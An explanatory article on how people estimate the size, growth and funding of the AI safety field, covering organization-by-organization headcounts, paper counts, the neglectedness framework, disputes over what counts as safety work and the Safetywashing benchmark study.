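# Estimating the Size, Growth and Spending of the AI Safety Field

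## What the estimates measure and why people make them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of this work and together spent $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists more than a hundred organizations, from one-person projects to government offices.

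There are no official statistics on the size, growth or spending of the AI safety field. Every available figure is someone's estimate based on staff pages, job profiles, grant records and conference proceedings, with some guessing where those records are incomplete.

### The basic terms

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. An engineer who tests whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon does technical safety work, meaning research and engineering on AI systems themselves. A lawyer who drafts rules requiring companies to report accidents does non-technical safety work, which includes governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy.

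Capabilities work aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Examples include training a model with several times the computing power of its predecessor and finding an algorithm that gets the same performance out of fewer chips. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the computing power used in training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010. It also reports that better algorithms have more than tripled each year the number of models that a given stock of chips can run. Some research makes a system both safer and more useful, and each estimator has to decide how to classify it.

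Most headcounts use the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time for a year. The unit matters because many people in the field spend only part of their time on safety. For example, a university centre with 20 employees who each spend a quarter of their working time on safety adds 5 FTEs to the total.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. They employ safety researchers, but many more of their staff build and sell those models. Nonprofits vary more in what they do. For example, METR measures what AI models can do without human help, and the Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy.

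In universities the typical unit is a professor with a few students and postdoctoral researchers, though some centres are larger, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Since 2023 governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Some organizations are start-ups, such as Goodfire, which works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer). Most of these organizations are small. More than half of the technical ones in McAleese's table have five or fewer FTEs, by a count of its rows.

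The field's money comes from four sources. Philanthropic donors, such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), support many of the nonprofits and some of the university groups. Governments fund their own institutes and give research grants. The frontier companies pay for their safety teams out of general budgets and seldom say how much they spend on them. Start-ups raise capital from investors, who may care about safety but expect a return. A single organization can draw on several of these sources, so employers and funders do not correspond one to one.

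### Who uses the figures

Funders want to know where the gaps in the field are. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that people's impression of the field's make-up shapes what they invest in. It suggests that the community build a training route into strategy and policy work, perhaps a master's or doctoral course, because total spending doubled in 2016, to about $6.6 million, while budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20%.

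People choosing a career ask a similar question about their own time. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment (making advanced systems follow human intentions) and control (keeping them in check if they do not). It says the number is in the tens for many other risks. A reader who assumed everybody was already working on AI might choose differently after seeing those numbers.

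Governments can use the totals to judge how much they contribute to the field. McAleese attributes 50 technical FTEs to the UK's AI Security Institute, about one in twelve of the 604 in his estimate of the active technical workforce. A cut or an increase in the institute's budget would noticeably change the size of the whole field.

Critics use staff numbers to check companies' claims about safety. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) asked four companies how many of their staff worked on safety. They declined to answer, so she turned to the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). The graders in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had already told OpenAI to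 rebuild its lost safety team capacity.

Similar counts of research can support either a call for more safety work or a complaint about what the field has displaced. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted papers at ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking research on AI ethics. Silva sees this growth as a problem because attention has moved away from harms that people already suffer, particularly harm to Black communities. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

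### Neglectedness

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. If a hundred people already work on a problem, they will have taken the most promising projects first, and the next person to join gets the best of what remains. Once ten thousand people work on it, a newcomer will struggle to find anything useful that nobody has tried. Because of these diminishing returns, the size of a field affects the value of joining it.

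80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the idea into a calculation. It splits the good that one extra worker does into three factors:

good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra worker)

The factors are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability is how much progress a given percentage increase in effort would bring. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker increases the effort, which depends only on how many people already work on the problem.

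McAleese estimates that the field had about 400 FTEs in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so one more FTE would have enlarged it by 0.25% in 2022 and 0.09% in 2025. If the problem's scale and solvability had stayed the same, a newcomer in 2025 would achieve a little over a third of what a newcomer in 2022 did. But AI systems became far more capable in those three years, which may well have changed both scale and solvability.

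Because problems differ so much in size, 80,000 Hours scores them on logarithmic scales, where a tenfold difference is worth two points. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets a neglectedness score of 8, one with 1,000 gets 6 and one with 10,000 gets 4. Overlooking half the people in a field therefore makes its score too high, by an amount that works out to 0.6 points. That error hardly matters when ranking whole problems, because the gaps between them can be so large. Global health, for example, receives over 1,000 times as much money as efforts to end factory farming. The error matters more to a donor choosing between two branches of AI safety or a critic comparing two companies.

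An older profile from 80,000 Hours, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, applies the argument to AI. It compared about $50 million of spending on the worst risks in 2020, and around 300 people working directly on them, with the billions spent on capabilities.

One of the framework's conditions is that a small field is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away. Few people work on the causes of ageing, for example, but this is partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. For AI safety, the question is whether companies' commercial interest in dependable products will solve the problem on its own. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* says that existing incentives do not necessarily favour work on the most serious risks.

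Indirect effort also makes the field hard to measure. An engineer who makes a chatbot more reliable in order to sell it may reduce some risks without being counted as part of the safety field. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts for indirect effort when it estimates solvability, because doubling direct effort achieves less when indirect effort is already solving much of the problem.

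Scale and neglectedness must also refer to the same problem. Comparing all the harm AI might do with only the number of people working on loss of control makes the field look more neglected than it is. The figures from 80,000 Hours vary with the definition, from around 1,000 people working on alignment and control to "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that even a well-staffed field may have approaches that hardly anyone pursues.

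### People, papers and money

Counting people comes closest to measuring effort. The common method is an organization count, which lists organizations and estimates the number of safety staff at each. It misses people who do safety research in places not labeled as AI safety organizations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI made this objection to McAleese, who agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field. The method also overcounts somewhat, because not everyone at these organizations works on safety. A headcount also gives a new student the same weight as the head of a laboratory, although 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

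Papers are public and dated, and a language model can sort tens of thousands of them. Silva used one to assign each of 69,290 papers, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva supplied the definitions rather than having the model learn them from the data, and calls them the main design decision in the study.

The share depends on which papers are counted. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the output of leading AI companies and universities using 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 on generative AI. That works out to about 12%, nearly twice Silva's highest figure. But they grouped reliability with safety and left out the large part of machine learning unrelated to generative models. Any count of papers also misses work that isn't written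 up as a paper, such as a company's internal testing, a briefing for legislators or a public campaign.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* argues that money is a little more objective than the other measures and easier to assess. A budget can also cover computing power and overheads, which a headcount leaves out. But prices vary. When a researcher left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI, the cost in the paper's estimate rose roughly tenfold, though the same person was doing the work. Several key researchers had made such moves, so part of the growth in spending came from higher salaries.

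Timing also complicates the estimates, because a university may spend a grant over the three years after a donor announces it. Money often passes through several organisations as well. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for a research centre at the Future of Humanity Institute through the Future of Life Institute. Adding up the donors' giving, the Future of Life Institute's grants and the centre's budget would count the same dollars three times.

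The headline figures below count different things, so they cannot be added together and do not confirm one another.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 FTEs | 2022 | Technical and non-technical safety workers, in McAleese's earlier estimate |
| About 1,100 FTEs | 2025 | Technical and non-technical safety workers at the organizations McAleese listed |
| 373 safety staff | March 2026 | People Glass.ai identified at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as reported in Mint |
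| 8.3% of accepted papers | 2026 | Papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, that a language model classed as AI safety |

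## Deciding what counts as AI safety work

Every estimate of the field's size depends on how the estimator defines AI safety work. For example, one estimator might count an engineer who trains a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, because alignment is a recognized safety topic. Another might leave her out because her employer would have paid for the work anyway to improve its product. If a company has a hundred engineers like her, the two estimates will differ by 100 FTEs because of their definitions alone.

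No authority decides what counts as AI safety work. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, wrote its own definition because it could find no widely accepted one. Estimators can use one of five tests to decide what to count, or combine several.

### Five tests

The easiest test is whether the employer calls itself a safety organization. McAleese's headcount largely uses this test. The information is on public websites, so others can repeat the count, and the total includes the managers and office staff who support the researchers. But organizations choose their own labels, and a company with a safety mission may employ many engineers who make its models more capable.

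Asking researchers whether they consider their own work safety would find people whom an organization count misses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a version of this test in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, by excluding any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. Researchers know best why they chose a project, but they also have reasons to use the label too broadly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that people tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work, that companies use the label for public relations, and that applicants use it to win grants. Other researchers avoid the label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that people who care about safety for other reasons are put off because the term is associated with human extinction.

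Estimators can avoid judging motives by checking whether a work's topic is on a list. ETO's list includes robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias and the monitoring of AI systems. Silva's has 19 topics adapted from published research agendas, including *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A list helps different people classify work consistently, but the result depends on who wrote the list. ETO counts bias as a safety topic, whereas Silva usually counts it as ethics. Silva has a category for policy and governance, but ETO says that public policy research is less likely to qualify. ETO also leaves out indirect effects, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI destabilizes governments. An estimator who chose ETO's list for its breadth would therefore miss much of the non-technical work.

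A stricter test is whether the work aims to reduce catastrophic harm. This suits a donor who wants to know how neglected the worst risks are, but aims are hard to observe. Silva had two language models judge how central safety or ethics was to each paper's purpose. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the simpler question of whether a paper might belong to safety or ethics, kappa was 0.89. Some philosophers also object to requiring that the harm be catastrophic. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for counting any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm of any size from AI systems.

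The last test is whether the work would have happened anyway for commercial reasons. This fits the neglectedness argument, since a donor gains little by paying for something that companies would have funded themselves. But nobody can observe what a company would have done in other circumstances, and the answer changes over time. Once companies sell AI agents that read customers' email, for example, protection against hijacking becomes a selling point. The test also excludes commercially motivated work that reduces risk, so it measures only what the safety field adds to commercial effort, which can be much less than the total effort going into safety.

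### Hard cases

The table applies the five tests to seven borderline cases. The answers are judgments about typical cases, and a careful estimator could reverse some of them. The topic column uses the lists from ETO and Silva.

| Work | Employer calls itself a safety organization | Researcher calls it safety | Topic is on a list | Aim is to reduce catastrophic harm | Would not happen for commercial reasons |
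|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | Sometimes | Often | Yes, on both | Sometimes | No |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, on both, with different limits | Often | Mostly yes |
| Defence against jailbreaks | Sometimes | Usually | Yes, on both | Depends on what the safeguard protects | Partly |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Rarely | Usually calls it security | Neither names it | Sometimes | No |
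| Bias audits | Rarely | Usually calls it ethics | ETO yes, Silva usually no | Rarely | Often yes |
| Content moderation | No | Sometimes | Only for an AI system's own output | Rarely | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Probably | Depends on the project | Partly, by its stated goal | Unclear |

How interpretability is classified affects a count of papers more than any other choice. Silva classifies research that gives general insight into how models reason as safety, and explanations meant for people affected by an AI decision as ethics. Interpretability makes up 35% of the papers Silva counts as safety, so a small change to that rule could noticeably change the total.

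A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Some defenses against jailbreaks clearly address a catastrophic risk, such as stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon, while others protect a company's reputation, such as stopping a shopping assistant from swearing. The same team may do both with the same technique, so knowing that it works on jailbreaks is not enough to determine the purpose of its work.

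Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes separating AI safety, which covers unintended harm, from AI security, which covers threats from adversaries. It notes that the *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety" more broadly and includes malicious use. Guarding weights could prevent a catastrophe, but a company would protect its weights anyway because they are among its most valuable property.

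Only some content moderation research counts as AI safety under ETO's definition. ETO excludes research that uses AI to solve problems already present in other domains, which would rule out a system that finds abusive posts on a social network. A filter on a chatbot's own answers fits the definition because the harm comes from the AI system itself.

### Companies that describe their whole mission as safety

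Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company announced on its website that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The company also says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

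All the company's staff could be counted because they have no other product to distract them and safety is part of the specification. Staff who build the model may also be making design choices that determine whether it is safe. But building a superintelligence is capabilities work by any ordinary definition, and a mission statement doesn't show how employees divide their time. The company has reportedly raised $8 billion, and its investors may want the superintelligence at least as much as the safety.

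Classifying the work makes more sense than classifying the company. At Safe Superintelligence, for example, the safety count should include someone who studies how to detect deception in a model but not a colleague who makes training faster. The same rule applies to any frontier company that describes its purpose as safe AI. If a company doesn't publish enough information to divide its staff this way, an estimator can list it on a separate line so that readers can include or exclude the whole company.

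The rule also works for smaller organizations with unusual approaches. Singh describes Conjecture, a start-up that has investigated an architecture meant to limit what an AI system can do and make its reasoning understandable to people. Its staff also build AI systems, but the main purpose of the design is to limit those systems, so the case for counting the staff is stronger.

### Dual-purpose work

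Dual-purpose work makes a system both safer and more useful or capable. Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but also better at following instructions and therefore easier to sell.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list a leading paper on this technique among the influential work on keeping AI systems under control. Ren and colleagues set out the opposing argument, which they call "business alignment". On this view, developers reduce human values to preferences about tasks such as summarizing documents and completing code, so better alignment mostly makes a model more useful for office work.

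Dual-purpose work can also increase risk. Testers have to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities to find out whether it could help with a cyberattack. The Singapore Consensus treats some of this testing as an area of mutual interest for developers, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

An estimator can count dual-purpose work in full, leave it out or count a fraction of it. If a hypothetical company has 40 FTEs on human feedback, which is dual-purpose, and 10 on containing a model that resists control, its safety staff is 50 FTEs by the first method, 10 by the second and 30 if each dual-purpose worker counts as half. The half is a guess, and a reader who sees only the 30 cannot tell how much it depends on that guess, so it is more informative to give both 10 and 50.

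ETO requires a direct connection to safe operation, so it excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, even though a more accurate system may also be more robust. Some such rule is necessary because almost any technical improvement could make some system a little safer.

### The *Safetywashing* study

In 2024 Ren and colleagues tried to replace arguments about dual-purpose work with measurements. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. If scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test for models) rise mostly when models become more capable, a company can improve its score just by training a larger model.

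The method had three steps. First, the researchers collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Next, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which models vary most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, and for chat models it captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared that score with each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result meant a safer model:

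capabilities correlation = correlation across models (capabilities score, safety benchmark score)

They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the most capable models are also the safest in exactly the same order, 0 if there is no consistent relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. Capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models, converted from percentages:

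| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.888 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| Social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.314 |
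| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.875 |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities. The researchers also found that a topic's name was a poor guide to whether its benchmarks would. For example, older tests of resistance to misleading text had high correlations, while jailbreak tests did not. The researchers proposed defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities research.

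The study counted benchmarks, not people, so it does not show that half of safety researchers do capabilities work. Hundreds of people may work on one benchmark and only three on another. The study also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, so its results have little bearing on interpretability.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary of the study, argued that more capable models tend to be newer and their developers may have applied more safety research to them, which could explain the correlations. The commenter added that choosing different models could change the result. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the models and benchmarks chosen, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve.

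Later work supports part of the study and strengthens the commenter's warning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capabilities benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. This is a further problem for topic lists, because two projects with the same label can measure different things.

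*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correlation between safety and capability scores can depend on which models are tested. Among the first nine models, the ability to recognize harmless behavior in records of AI agents at work had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge, but this fell to 0.16 with 20 models. Other ways of scoring the same test still had strong correlations, including 0.71 for a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing safe and unsafe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.

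An estimator can use these correlations to pick out work that deserves a closer look. They are too sensitive to the choice of models and scoring to be the only basis for deciding which researchers to count.

### Harms to people today

The longest-running dispute about the boundary is whether to include work on discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI systems already cause. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) distinguishes safety researchers, who have historically emphasized robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk, from ethics researchers, who have emphasized fairness, accountability and immediate social effects. A definition of AI safety based on catastrophe excludes most ethics researchers.

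Critics say this exclusion has practical consequences. Silva examined the policies in which frontier companies say what would make them add safeguards or stop. Most set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control but have none for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. These policies influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funding, so harms outside the definition receive less attention. Yet such harms are well documented. For example, a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care.

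Silva also found several papers reporting that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align models, harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethics problem. An estimator who counts the filter as safety work but classifies the study of its failures as something else leaves out part of the work of making AI safe.

*AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) argues that an AI system could cause structural harm and still pass as safe if the harm isn't obvious. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that a narrow definition of AI safety may lead people who doubt predictions of human extinction to resist safety measures.

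The best argument for the narrow definition is that a wide one hides how little work addresses catastrophe. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. That work can make a medical classifier more reliable, but a donor worried about AI escaping human control would be wrong to conclude from it that plenty of researchers already work on that problem.

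Silva's own figures support counting ethics papers separately. Even under a narrow definition, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers had control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main topic. Adding the confirmed ethics papers would nearly triple the total, to 6,408, without adding to those 28. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the most urgent concern needs a figure that shows this shortage. Keeping ethics separate for that purpose does not imply that discrimination matters less.

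The figure of 28 probably understates the work on catastrophic risks. Silva gave each paper one main topic, so the count can miss work by some interpretability and jailbreak-testing researchers who have these risks in mind. Like any count of papers, it also misses unpublished work. Silva nevertheless treats the small number as further evidence against the field, arguing that researchers justify it by pointing to catastrophe but mostly study other things.

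The disagreement is partly about facts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that near-term and long-term problems share methods, including ways to make systems withstand attacks. If they are right, much of the work in a wide count also helps against catastrophe. If the methods stop working on far more capable systems, a wide count would make the field look better prepared than it is. The rest of the disagreement is about which harms deserve priority, which a more accurate headcount won't resolve.

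### Publishing a narrow and a wide figure

Estimators can produce useful numbers without settling the dispute over what counts as AI safety work if they publish a narrow and a wide figure and state the criteria for each. The narrow figure might include only work that aims to reduce catastrophic harm and that companies would not have funded for commercial reasons alone. The wide figure could add dual-purpose work, the protection of model weights and efforts to prevent present harms such as discrimination.

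Everyone in the narrow figure should also be in the wide one, and both should use the same date and unit. Otherwise the gap between them is hard to interpret. For example, a count based on ETO's list covers a broad range of technical topics but could leave out a policy researcher who belongs in a narrow count of work on catastrophic risk. Listing each addition to the narrow figure separately, with companies such as Safe Superintelligence on their own line, lets readers who prefer a different boundary calculate their own total.

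## Counting people organization by organization

Most estimates of how many people work on AI safety come from adding up the number of people at each organization. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, published one such estimate in 2022 and another in September 2025. He included the full list in 2025 so readers could check it, and several found mistakes.

### How the method works

The estimator starts by finding the organizations. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, also gave him data. McAleese included organizations that focus on or contribute significantly to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

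Next, the estimator records each organization's founding date and any closing date. The estimator uses closing dates to exclude defunct groups from the current total and founding dates to plot growth. A closing date can also mark the end of one kind of work. McAleese lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a technical organization that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organization that began that year.

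Estimating staff numbers takes the most judgment, because an organization's website usually shows how many people work there but not how they divide their time. McAleese guessed based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For large companies, he also used their safety research agendas to judge how many people were doing the work. When a reader asked whether the staff numbers came from Gemini, McAleese replied that he had used it to find organizations and had then visited their websites himself.

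Finally, the estimator adds up the FTEs at every organization that is still active.

### Counts before 2025

In 2022 McAleese collected existing estimates of the number of full-time technical researchers, which were about 50 for 2020, fewer than 100 for 2021 and between 100 and 200 for 2022. His own count was higher, at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents, probably in part because he included more organizations. He also added a row for about 80 people who worked independently, in universities or in training programs. He found them by looking up everyone who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research.

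That count covered only work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One reader thought the non-technical figure in McAleese's draft was far too high and cut it from 93 to about 55. The reader objected mainly that McAleese had counted people at broad research institutes who worked on other subjects. McAleese accepted some of the changes. For example, he lowered his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies many aspects of AI, to about 4 FTEs.

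80,000 Hours made its own estimate at about the same time. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated about 400 FTEs, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. Hilton left out people still training for this work, as well as ethics and safety work that reduces existential risk only indirectly.

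Hilton combined three estimates, which 80,000 Hours published with their 90% confidence intervals:

| Source of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which includes a share of academic research | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
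| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

He took the geometric mean of the three estimates (the cube root of their product), which gives one very high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would. The results are about 312 technical FTEs and 107 in governance and strategy, or 419 in total, which fits the published figure of around 400.

Hilton and McAleese both arrived at about 400, but their agreement is weak confirmation because McAleese's count was one of Hilton's three inputs. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count noticed that the AI Watch database seemed to lack Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

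Until December 2022, the 80,000 Hours website put the field at 300 people. Hilton explained that the increase to 400 came from a better estimate, not from growth in the field. The new estimate took him about two days, compared with a few hours for the old one. He didn't think more work on the estimate would be worthwhile because the field was highly neglected whether it had 300 people or 400.

He also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, but this figure is little more than a guess because its 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

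### The 2025 count and its arithmetic

In 2025 McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The underlying numbers differ slightly between his text and his tables. The last column below shows totals recalculated from the rows in his tables.

| | McAleese's text | Total line of his table | Sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organizations | 70 | 70 | 69 |
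| Technical FTEs | 629 | 645 | 629 |
| Active technical organizations | 67 | No figure | 66 |
| Active technical FTEs | 604 | No figure | 604 |
| Non-technical organizations | 49 | 45 | 45 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 500 | 489 | 489 |

The technical discrepancy appears to be left over from a correction. An earlier version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and gave a total of 645 in both the text and the table. After a reader pointed out the duplicate, McAleese replaced the two rows with one listing 30 FTEs. He corrected the total in the text but not the one under the table.

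For the non-technical organizations, the text originally matched the table. McAleese later raised the figures in the text to 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, but the table still has 45 rows. The four missing organizations would have only 11 FTEs between them. He had told a reader he would add more of the frontier companies, so the four may include some of those.

These slips barely affect the headline figure. The total is 1,104 FTEs using the numbers in the text and 1,093 using the rows, and both round to 1,100.

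The guesses in individual rows matter more. Of the 45 non-technical entries, 29 are multiples of five, which suggests McAleese often rounded. Six organizations account for 35% of the active technical FTEs: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29). These six are the best place to start checking the count, since a 50% error in the AI Security Institute's figure would change the total as much as overlooking five groups of five people.

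The breakdown by topic is less reliable than the total because McAleese gave each technical organization only one category. For example, he counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. He writes that the three largest categories by FTEs are miscellaneous research, the safety of large language models and interpretability, but his rows for active organizations add up to 100 FTEs for evaluations and only 82 for the safety of large language models.

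### Corrections from readers

Readers who knew some of the organizations offered corrections in both directions. The table shows how each would change McAleese's total.

| Entry | McAleese's 2025 figure | Reader's correction | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | About 18 | Up by 8 |
| Google DeepMind's technical safety staff | 30 | More than 40 | Up by at least 10 |
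| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | Perhaps a quarter relevant, or about 6 | Down by about 19 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | Similar problem, no figure given | Down by about 11 if a quarter is relevant |
| Governance teams at Anthropic and xAI | None | Count them if other companies' teams count | Up by an unknown amount |
| Chinese technical groups | 10, all at Peking University | Many missing | Up by an unknown amount |

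If a quarter of the Ada Lovelace Institute's work is relevant, the quantified corrections would together lower the total by about 12 FTEs, or 1%. They would raise the technical figure by about 18 FTEs and lower the non-technical figure by about 30, so the split between the two would change more than the total.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI corrected McAleese's estimate for the center. He thought its website would have given a better figure, but warned that some of the people it lists don't work on safety. Outsiders can therefore miscount an organization's safety staff even when it lists its staff publicly.

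The Leverhulme Centre's entry has the same fault that readers found in 2022. A member of its staff said the centre covers a wide range of topics in ethics, governance and the humanities. He thought only part of it was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, mainly a team that tests AI systems and a group that studies AI risk. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organization, may have overestimated some and could lower this one.

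The centre's entry rose from about 4 FTEs in the 2022 count to 25 in 2025, and most of that increase probably comes from counting more of its staff. The 2025 list also includes the AI Now Institute, which mainly studies AI's present effects on society and would not have met the 2022 definition. Some of the apparent growth in non-technical work, from 100 to 500 FTEs, therefore comes from a wider definition.

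The same reader's objection that McAleese included Google DeepMind but left out other frontier companies is only partly right. The non-technical table gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10 FTEs each but omits Anthropic and xAI. The technical table includes Anthropic but not xAI. Across both tables, McAleese counts 105 FTEs at these four companies, far below the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found there six months later.

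The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. He suggested searching Chinese research institutes and "Responsible AI" programs at American universities. Whether those programs belong in the count depends on how AI safety is defined, and he asked McAleese to publish his criteria for inclusion.

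### The people an organization count misses

The most serious objection is that the method misses people who do safety work outside safety organizations. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI knew from experience that universities employ many such people, and expected the same elsewhere. He thought the count missed many more people than it wrongly included.

McAleese accepted the objection and gave the example of a language model researcher who spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods. A count based on a list of safety organizations would miss this person. The exchange also covered people who work almost entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organization. Another reader mentioned the large social science literature on AI governance.

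McAleese's 2022 count had an "other" category, and he said he might add one to the 2025 count. The 2025 list includes more than a dozen university groups and two individual researchers, but has no general row for people outside the listed organizations. The 300 technical FTEs of 2022 and the 600 of 2025 therefore don't cover quite the same population.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 count put the number of people doing technical safety work in 2016 at under 50, while the 2025 count put it at over 100. If each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the latest one must be missing people too. The reader suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

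That correction is probably too large. McAleese had found more organizations since 2022, but he had also changed how he estimated staff numbers for past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organization had grown steadily since it was founded. In 2025 he used each organization's current staff count for every year of its existence, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs as far back as 2010. This change raised the figure for 2016 without identifying anyone he had previously missed.

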